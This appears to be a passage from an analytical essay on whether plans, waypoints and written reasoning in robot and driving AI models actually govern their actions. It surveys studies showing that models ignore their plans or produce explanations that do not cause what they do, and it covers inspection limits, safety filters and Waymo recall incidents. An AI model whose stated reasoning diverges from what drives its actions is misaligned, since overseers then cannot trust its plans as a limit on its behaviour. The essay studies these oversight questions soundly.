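Xie and colleagues first tried feeding the distance and direction to the target into every layer of the action expert. Sensitivity rose to 348%, but the success rate was only 15%. The displacement to the target is roughly the sum of the movements the network is learning to predict. If the target is 16 centimetres away and the arm has eight steps to get there, the network can predict 2 centimetres a step without using the images. If it ignores the images, it can't correct the arm when the planner's target is slightly off.

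Their final design, normalised goal modulation, discourages this shortcut. The extra connection lets the target influence the early, rough stage of generating a movement, then shuts off during the final refinement. The researchers also added noise to the targets during training and omitted them 15% of the time, so the network had to keep using the images.

| Version | Sensitivity to erasing the target | Response to images, relative to the original | Success with the plan | Success with targets erased |
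|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6% | 100% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Target fed into every layer | 348% | 27% | 15% | About 1% |
| Normalised goal modulation | 42.6% | 82% | 96.2% | 88.8% |

The middle row used a slower planner that writes one number at a time, so its comparison with the other two is less exact.

In the final design, erasing the targets reduced task completion by 7.4 percentage points. With 500 runs in each condition, chance would seldom produce a difference of more than about 4 points, so this robot does use its targets. But it still completed almost 89% of the tasks when every waypoint was an instruction to stay put, so an inspector couldn't rely on editing the plan to prevent an action.

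Xie and colleagues built the original system for this experiment, and it differs from the standard π0.5. The 0.6% figure therefore shows what can happen in a hierarchical system, but not how often it happens in the systems companies use. They trained each version only once. They ran the erasure tests in LIBERO, whose scenes vary so little that the images nearly determine the task. More varied training might make a policy depend more on its plan. On a real two-armed robot, the final design succeeded in 51 of 60 trials and the version without the new connection in 46, a difference that chance could easily explain.

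Xie and colleagues erased targets but didn't check whether giving the arm a different target would send it to a different object, a test that matters more to a supervisor.

### Plans in words

A policy can similarly fail to follow a written plan. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a version of π0 to write a plan in words before acting. When they tested it on the ten tasks it was trained on, its plans were always correct, and most failures occurred because its movements didn't match the plan. In one example with a new combination of objects, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the arm picked up the cream cheese.

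Wu and colleagues added a check that runs while the robot operates. For each step of the plan, the model generates ten action sequences. A simulator predicts how each would end, and GPT-4o, a vision-language model, judges whether the predicted result matches the written step. The robot executes the first sequence that passes. Wu and colleagues tested the check in simulation on familiar tasks and under several kinds of change, with at least 500 runs for each figure below.

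| Condition | π0 without plans | With written plans | With plans and the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 85% | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 73% | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 72% | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects added or replaced | 84% | 91% | 98% |
| New camera position and background | 28% | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of familiar steps | 16% | 38% | 53% |

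Writing a plan helped most with new combinations and didn't help on average when the view changed. The check helped in every condition, but it can only choose among the movements that the policy proposes. Suppose a task has four steps and the policy completes the whole task 25% of the time, which means it completes each step about 71% of the time. If ten attempts at each step failed independently and the check never made a mistake, the robot would complete almost every task. With the new camera position it completed 45%, so probably either the ten attempts tended to fail together or the check often made mistakes.

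These experiments predicted the results with an exact copy of the simulator in which the robot was acting. A real robot would need a learned world model, which can be wrong in unfamiliar scenes. GPT-4o also judged only whether the step had succeeded, so it could approve a movement that put the soup in the basket but also knocked a glass off the table. To turn the check into a limit, engineers would at least have to make the robot stop when none of the ten sequences passes.

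Driving models provide more evidence that a written explanation may have little influence on what a model does. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning of four driving models before they chose a path. For example, they replaced a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian with one saying that the road was clear. After subtracting the effect of merely rephrasing the original sentence, they found that changing its meaning moved the planned path far less than blanking the cameras did.

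Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, so an effect that is small by comparison could still matter on the road. But *CausalDriveBench* (2026) also found that the reasoning had little effect. It gave the model reasons for emergency braking, turning and accelerating in the same scene, and the planned paths were nearly identical as long as the model had either images or a record of the car's recent motion. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), removing the written reasoning barely changed the driving scores, while removing information about the car's motion and route lowered them a lot.

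Some robot models do depend on what they write or predict. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) found that editing one policy's written reasoning was a workable way to correct its behaviour. In *EWAM* (2026), altering a model's internal predictions of the future made it perform worse on all five tasks tested. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared π0.5 with NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 and found that language affected their actions to different degrees and in different parts of the network. Engineers therefore have to measure this dependence for each model.

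### Why matching words and actions isn't enough

Counting how often a robot's actions match its plans does not show whether the plans cause the actions. If a car writes "stop for the pedestrian" in its reasoning and then stops, the image of the pedestrian may have produced both the text and the stop. The car might have stopped even if the text had been "keep going".

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, define a stricter test. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car has to turn right, and the original scene must have no other way to restore the old action. They prove that a policy that passes will always produce matching reasoning and actions, assuming a perfect judge of what matches. A policy whose reasoning and actions match can still fail the test, because it can write a consistent explanation without using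 it to compute the action.

Foutter and colleagues also trained a driving model with rewards for reasoning that was consistent with the scene, its own earlier steps and the action. When they altered scenes to create rare situations, the model was 1.6 times as responsive as a leading alternative. This is a useful improvement, but they acknowledge that consistency doesn't prove how the model computes its actions.

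Training can also improve the match between the plan and the arm's movements by changing how the planner describes them. In *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*, Wulff, Tavella and colleagues (2026) generated several pairs of descriptions and movements, scored how well each pair matched, and trained the planner to prefer the better ones. This training changed only the planner, so the arm's policy doesn't get better at following the descriptions. The descriptions may still become a better guide to what the arm will do, which would help a person working beside it.

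### When the robot takes the wrong object

A policy can also respond to a command with the wrong action. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) gave a real robot the task of putting a screw on a plate. Google's Gemini 3.0 planned the steps and sent the low-level policy the command "grasp the screw", but the arm picked up a corn cob. Gemini detected the error, sent a command to release the corn and then repeated "grasp the screw". The arm picked up the corn again, and on the next two attempts it picked up a mushroom.

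The planner had the right plan and detected each mistake, but it had no command that would produce the right movement. The word "screw" didn't appear in the robot's training data, so repeating it couldn't help. Anyone who read only the commands would have concluded that the robot was trying to pick up a screw.

Chen and colleagues responded by training the low-level policy on many more kinds of command. Software expanded about 38,000 task labels into nearly 2 million commands, including movements such as "move left" and instructions to pick up the object at given image coordinates. The planner could then switch to another kind of command when one failed.

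| Average share of steps completed | Screw task | All ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy without a planner | 60% | 48% |
| Planner limited to subtasks in words | 30% | 64% |
| Planner with all kinds of command | 80% | 84% |

Each task had few trials, so the figures for the screw are rough. In a separate experiment, people who could choose any kind of command got the robot to complete almost every task. This suggests that the arm could make the necessary movements and that much of the difficulty was in telling it which ones to make.

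The policy doesn't follow even simple commands literally. When Chen and colleagues told it to "move left" while the gripper was empty, the arm typically moved left and down towards an object it could pick up. If the gripper was already holding something, the arm might head for a container instead. These movements usually followed such a command in the training data. This often helps, because a vague command produces a sensible action. But an inspector who reads "move left" can't conclude that the arm will only move left. If a wine glass is there, the robot may try to pick it up.

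### Hiding the instruction

One structural remedy is to withhold the user's instruction from the low-level policy, so that it can't follow the instruction and ignore the plan. In *τ0-VLA* (2026), the low-level policy's only language command is the subtask that the planner writes. Chen and colleagues' low-level policy also receives only the planner's commands and the camera image.

*ProGAL-VLA* (Darabi and Trivedi, 2026) goes further by requiring the plan to refer to an object in the scene. A planner turns the instruction into a short subgoal, such as "grasp green mug". Separately, an object detector lists the objects in view and their positions. The system compares the subgoal with each object and assigns the objects weights that add up to 1. The weighted average of the objects' descriptions becomes the goal g, a list of numbers. The action policy receives g, the images and the robot's state,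 but not the instruction.

The weights also show when the instruction is ambiguous. With weights wᵢ, the entropy is

H = −Σ wᵢ log wᵢ.

If one mug has a weight of 0.98 and the other 0.02, H is about 0.10. If both have 0.5, H is about 0.69, and the robot should ask which one the user means. In tests with deliberately ambiguous instructions, ProGAL-VLA asked for clarification 81% of the time, compared with 9% for OpenVLA, the model its action policy is based on.

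Darabi and Trivedi also estimated how little the instruction influenced the actions, on a scale where 1 means no influence.

| Type of instruction | OpenVLA | ProGAL-VLA with the instruction sent to the action policy | ProGAL-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Spatial | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Relational | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.19 |

The difference between the last two columns suggests that hiding the instruction accounts for much of the improvement. All these tests took place in simulation.

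### What hiding the instruction guarantees

The design ensures that, once the goal, the images and the robot's state are known, the instruction has no further effect on the action. This property is called conditional independence. Darabi and Trivedi use it to prove that

I(L; a | O, s) = I(L; g | O, s) − I(L; g | a, O, s),

where L is the instruction, a the action, O the images and s the robot's state. The left side measures, in bits, how much the action reveals about the instruction to someone who already knows the scene. The right side is the information about the instruction that enters the goal, minus the part that doesn't show in the action.

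Suppose a mug and a plate are on the table, the instruction names each half the time, and the goal always records which one. The goal then carries one bit about the instruction. If the arm always takes the named object, the instruction's influence on the action is also one bit. If the arm takes the named object 90% of the time, the influence is about 0.53 bits. If it always takes the mug, the influence is zero.

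The formula holds in all three cases, so hiding the instruction prevents it from bypassing the goal but doesn't ensure that the policy uses the goal. The policy still receives the images, and can learn from them that people usually want the mug first. Darabi and Trivedi also state a stronger assumption, that the images also affect the action only through the goal. Their policy violates this assumption because it receives the images directly, but their proof needs only the weaker version.

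The system may also choose the wrong object. If the detector mistakes a laptop for a tray, the system can match "pick up the tray" to the laptop with high confidence. Because g is an average of object descriptions, it specifies the object better than the action, so "pick up the mug" and "push the mug" could produce nearly the same goal.

A policy that uses the right goal can still cause harm while pursuing it. The kitchen robot may take the correct plate but knock two glasses off the table on the way, or put the plate in the rack so hard that it breaks. Conditional independence restricts where the policy gets its information but doesn't limit how it moves.

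### When a plan sets a boundary

Suppose an inspector reads the kitchen robot's plan, finds no step involving the laptop, and wants to conclude that the laptop will stay dry. The inspector can rely on the plan as a limit on the robot's behavior only if four conditions hold.

1. The plan causes the action. Changing the plan changes what the robot does to match, and removing the plan stops the robot.
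2. Each skill has limited effects. While the robot picks up a plate, something prevents it from pushing the laptop into the sink.
3. The robot can check each skill's entry conditions. Before it starts the placing skill, it can confirm that it is holding a plate.
4. Violations are visible. If the laptop moves, something other than the low-level policy detects it.

The plan can't determine every detail of a movement, because the arm has to adjust when a mug isn't exactly where the plan puts it. In the strictest version of Foutter and colleagues' model, the scene affects the action only through the written reasoning. A controller built that way would receive "turn right" but no image of the road. Xie and colleagues' 15% success rate shows how poorly a policy can perform when it relies on its target and largely ignores the images. It's better for the plan to determine which object the robot uses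 and what it does with it, and for the images to determine the details of the movement. The policy can still vary those details, so its effects need a separate limit.

Entry conditions need a separate check because current policies often start when they shouldn't. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026), two versions of GR00T began to move in every test where the requested action was impossible. When the instruction described no task that the robot could carry out, it performed a task that wasn't requested. An interlock that only checks whether the robot has received a command doesn't prevent this, because impossible commands also pass the check. The theorems about combining separately tested skills also assume that the robot can detect when a skill may start.

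To detect violations, the system has to check more than whether each step succeeded. In *EMERGE-Policy* (2026), every subgoal specifies an object, the intended change and a test for completion, which makes a missed step easy to notice. But *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark of long robot tasks, points out that a robot can complete every subgoal and still do them in the wrong order or do something forbidden. For example, a robot that loads every plate and also a laptop would still have every subgoal marked complete.

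### Skills, waypoints and language compared

The form of the plan makes some of these conditions much easier to meet.

| Condition | Fixed list of skills | Waypoints | Free language |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan causes the action | Largely, if each skill is a separate program | Engineers can measure and enforce it | Depends on the model and the command |
| Effects are limited | Only with added limits | The path can be limited, but not every consequence | Only with added limits |
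| Entry conditions can be checked | Where sensors can measure them | For positions, but not for what an object is | Usually only with learned vision |
| Violations are visible | If a separate sensor checks the result | Yes, for departures from the path | If something compares the action with the command |

A fixed list of skills works best when each skill is a separate program that runs only when the planner selects it. The arm then stays still if the planner selects nothing. This protection largely disappears when a single network receives the skill's name as an input, because the network can ignore the name or carry out another skill. To check for this, engineers have to give the network different skill names in the same scene and see whether its behaviour changes. Even when skills are separate programs, they can act on the wrong object, as when a picking skill takes a laptop instead of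 a plate.

Waypoints contain no information about laptops, but they make departures from the plan easy to measure. Suppose the kitchen robot's gripper must stay within 5 centimetres of the line between two waypoints and moves at up to 25 centimetres a second. A safety filter checks its position every 0.02 seconds, and the arm takes 0.2 seconds to stop, slowing down evenly. The gripper can travel 0.5 centimetres before the next check and another 2.5 while stopping, so the filter has to start braking once the gripper is 2 centimetres from the line.

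This limit holds even for a policy that ignores its waypoints, as Xie and colleagues' original system did. It doesn't depend on the camera, and an inspector can test it with a ruler. However, the policy can correct the path by only 2 centimetres before it needs a new plan. The filter limits only the distance from the planned path, so if the planner draws that path through a wine glass, the arm will follow it.

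Free language meets the fewest conditions by itself. Testers can't try every sentence, and even a clear command can produce the wrong action, as it did four times in a row with Chen and colleagues' robot. A written plan is still useful as a warning, since a supervisor who sees "put the laptop in the dishwasher" has good reason to stop the robot, but a harmless plan is much weaker evidence that the robot will do no harm.

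Designers can combine the three. A language model could choose from a fixed list of skills, each skill could produce waypoints, and a filter could keep the arm close to them. An inspector could then check which skills can run and how far the arm can stray from its path. The robot would still rely on a learned vision system to tell whether the object in its gripper is a plate or a laptop, unless the engineers added a sensor that could distinguish them, such as a metal detector.

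## What driverless cars show about limits in use

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, combines several of these methods in more than 4,000 cars on public roads. US law requires the company to report safety defects, so anyone can read official accounts of what went wrong and how Waymo responded.

### How Waymo combines the methods

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a large learned model that uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to propose a path for the car. The model also produces a structured description of the scene, including objects, their attributes and the layout of the road, which other software can use to check the path. A slower vision-language model helps with unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is clear, this second model can prompt the car to turn around.

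In Waymo's cars, a separate layer checks every proposed path, much like a safety filter, but it is unclear how firm its limits are. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes the layer as "AI-based" and also as a "hard backstop" that enforces physical constraints and traffic laws. The post doesn't list the constraints or mention a proof like the one behind the Simplex architecture. A minimum braking distance could be a hard limit if the measurements came straight from lidar, but a rule against passing a stopped school bus depends on recognising the bus and its flashing lights. The layer may also share some of the main model's errors, since Waymo says that the model supplies signals for checking paths.

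The cars also have limits outside their driving software. When its driving software is uncertain, a car can request remote assistance, which is information or advice from a person elsewhere. Each car may operate only under stated conditions, such as certain roads, weather and speeds, which are called its operational design domain. Waymo classifies its cars as Level 4. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, explains this category in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Within its domain, a Level 4 car must handle failures and come to a safe stop without a driver taking over.

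Waymo objects to pure end-to-end systems partly because nobody can easily tell how they reach a decision. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models hallucinate, and that a car can't reload and try again. Rivals trust their networks' reasoning, and some consider detailed maps unnecessary. Waymo has a commercial interest in its argument, because strict standards would favour the company with the longest driving record.

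### What failed in the first recalls

Waymo owns its whole fleet, so a recall usually means a software update or a change in where the cars operate. The company describes the defect in a report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator.

American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software has features that keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. These features had not caused this problem until August, when a new release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the way and moved it. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.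 Its fix, which reached every car by 17 November, put staying stopped for the bus ahead of clearing the way.

The cars had recognised the buses well enough to stop, so detecting an unfamiliar scene would not have solved this problem. The software's priorities let a wrong prediction override a traffic law. Both sides of the end-to-end debate can cite this case. Waymo's engineers traced the fault to particular features and a particular release within weeks, which would probably be harder in a single network. Rivals can reply that the fault came from separate features interacting in a way nobody had foreseen.

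In April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The report doesn't explain why. The car would have passed a test that checked only whether it detected the hazard.

The construction-zone recall in June had more than one cause. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs in April and drove into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to the report, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to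 recognise the construction zone.

Better recognition alone wouldn't help a car that enters a closed lane to avoid something else. Engineers also can't forbid closed lanes entirely, since driving past a cone may sometimes be the only way to avoid a crash. Waymo's update improved recognition, changed the cars' priorities, and made them slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Slowing down is a sensible precaution because a car can do it without being certain that it is in one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

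### What happened after the fixes

The cars entered closed lanes again that autumn. Recall documents list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, as Rivers reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, Waymo changed the operating domain on 6 November to make such incidents less likely, but the last three happened after the change. No one was hurt in the 11 incidents.

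Also on 6 November, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company suspended commercial freeway rides everywhere the same day, as Kelety reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The department will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

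Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerns the closed lanes, and on 30 November Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a permanent fix. The other follows a collision in May. A car had correctly stopped for a police officer directing traffic, but passing vehicles then hid the officer. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car drove on without permission and hit a vehicle that came out from behind the obstruction. The car needed to remember the officer's signal once the officer was out of view. Waymo completed the update for this second recall on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

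The school-bus fix is also in doubt. In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing it because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said every car had the update. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

In one of the later incidents, the software asked for help and received a wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, a car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and asked remote assistance whether the bus had active signals. A person in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB investigators counted six vehicles that passed the bus, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles, and there was no crash.

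| Event | Did the car detect what mattered? | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Yes | A prediction, and the priority it received |
| School bus in Austin, January 2026 | It was unsure and asked | The human's answer |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Yes | The response, which was to slow down but not stop |
| Phoenix ramp closures, April 2026 | No | Recognition |
| Bay Area closed lanes, May 2026 | Unclear | Recognition, priorities or both |
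| Hidden police officer, May 2026 | Yes, at first | Continuing to obey the signal |
| Closed lanes, October and November 2026 | Not in at least eight of 11 cases | Recognition; unclear in the other three |

Almost any list of road hazards would include school buses, floods and roadworks, so a failure to anticipate them can't explain much of this record. Several of the problems would also have remained if only recognition had improved. If the validation layer checked every path, as Waymo describes, it must have let these paths through. None of the three earlier recall reports mentions the layer, so it's unclear from them whether it lacked a suitable rule or received a wrong description of the scene.

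### Software fixes and restrictions

A software fix can remove the cause of a problem while keeping the service running, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it has worked. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, so a fault that occurred once in a million trips would occur about every two weeks. Being 95% confident that the rate was no higher than that would require about three million trips without a failure, or six weeks of driving by the whole fleet. Even then, the result would apply only to the mix of roadworks, weather and school traffic in those weeks. Waymo's engineers had validated the school-bus update before releasing it.

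California's freeway ban is much easier to check, and it comes close to an inspectable boundary. Anyone who sees a Waymo on a California freeway with nobody behind the wheel knows that it has broken the limit. The ban also works whether a car failed to recognise the cones or gave something else priority, so regulators didn't have to settle that question first.

Narrower restrictions lose some of these advantages. After the flood incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars out of areas at times when faster roads there were more likely to flood. To check this, an outsider would need to know which roads and weather conditions Waymo had excluded. CBS News reported that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests that the April restriction had gaps. The operational change on 6 November didn't prevent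 the three incursions on 9 November either.

Regulators don't treat such restrictions as a complete answer. In a letter to Waymo, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA classed the flood restriction as an interim remedy and asked the company to describe a final one. Restrictions also take a service away from riders, which gives companies a reason to prefer software fixes. In December 2025, Waymo declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts because it considered its recent fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Suspending service in Austin while school buses were running would have prevented the January incident.

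### When the fallback causes harm

A driverless car's fallback is usually to stop or pull over, and either can be dangerous. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, then struck the same person. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged the person along the road. Pulling over is normally safer than blocking a lane, but not when someone is trapped under the car. A safe fallback therefore required the car to recognise what had happened, just as ordinary driving does. Cruise lost its permits to test in California and stopped testing nationwide, according to CNN's *Waymo recalls software after two self-driving cars hit the same truck* (2024). Government agencies found that the company had not been open about the dragging.

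Stopping can cause harm too, especially when many cars do it at once. In December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to more than 137,000 customers and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a junction with dead traffic lights as one where drivers take turns, but many cars froze instead, and the remote assistance service received more requests than it could handle. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises an investigation by Fast Company magazine, reports that the cars stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times and that people had to remove about 60 of them by hand. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another held up firefighters on their way to the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times. The company suspended service after the mayor demanded it.

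A remote help service can work well on ordinary days and still fail in a power cut. Suppose 1,000 cars each need help once every ten hours, and each request takes a person one minute. On average, fewer than two people are busy. If a power cut makes every car ask for help once every ten minutes, the service needs 100 people. With fewer, requests pile up while the cars block the road. A company that staffs for average demand therefore can't provide the always-available mentor that the theorems about asking for help assume.

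San Francisco officials have since concluded that the cars work well in normal conditions but have problems in unusual ones. They now use geofences, which are boundaries on the cars' maps, to keep the cars away from large events. This restricts the domain in advance, so it doesn't rely on hundreds of cars finding safe places to stop in a crowd.

### A good average is not a bound

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or about 841 fewer crashes over the whole distance. Crashes with serious injuries were 95% less frequent.

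Adjustments to the comparison account for only part of the difference. Waymo raises the human figure to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit research organisation, also found an injury-crash rate 81% below the human benchmark, using crash reports filed between July 2021 and December 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president said the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

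These figures describe average performance on the roads in the comparison, and the human benchmark excludes freeways. They also count only crashes, so a Waymo car that drives into a closed lane affects them only if it hits something. The 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November would not add to them.

An average can also hide very poor performance in a rare situation that does cause crashes. Suppose such a situation arises once every million miles, and human drivers have an injury crash in 0.1% of these encounters. If driverless cars had one in 10% of them, they would be 100 times as dangerous as human drivers in that situation. Yet Waymo's overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.77 injury crashes per million miles, and its advantage over human drivers would shrink only from 82% to 80%.

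Shared software makes such weaknesses more important, because many cars can make the same mistake before anyone corrects it. CNN reported an early example in Phoenix, where a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. A Waymo car wrongly predicted how the pickup would move and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Human drivers also copy each other's mistakes, as the queue of vehicles passing the Austin school bus shows, but a faulty software update can introduce the same error into a whole fleet overnight.

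The average still matters. If the cars cause far fewer injuries than the drivers they replace, banning them from every road because they lack a guarantee would probably lead to more injuries. California kept most of the benefit by limiting its ban to freeways, so the cars still run on city streets, where the evidence for them is strongest.
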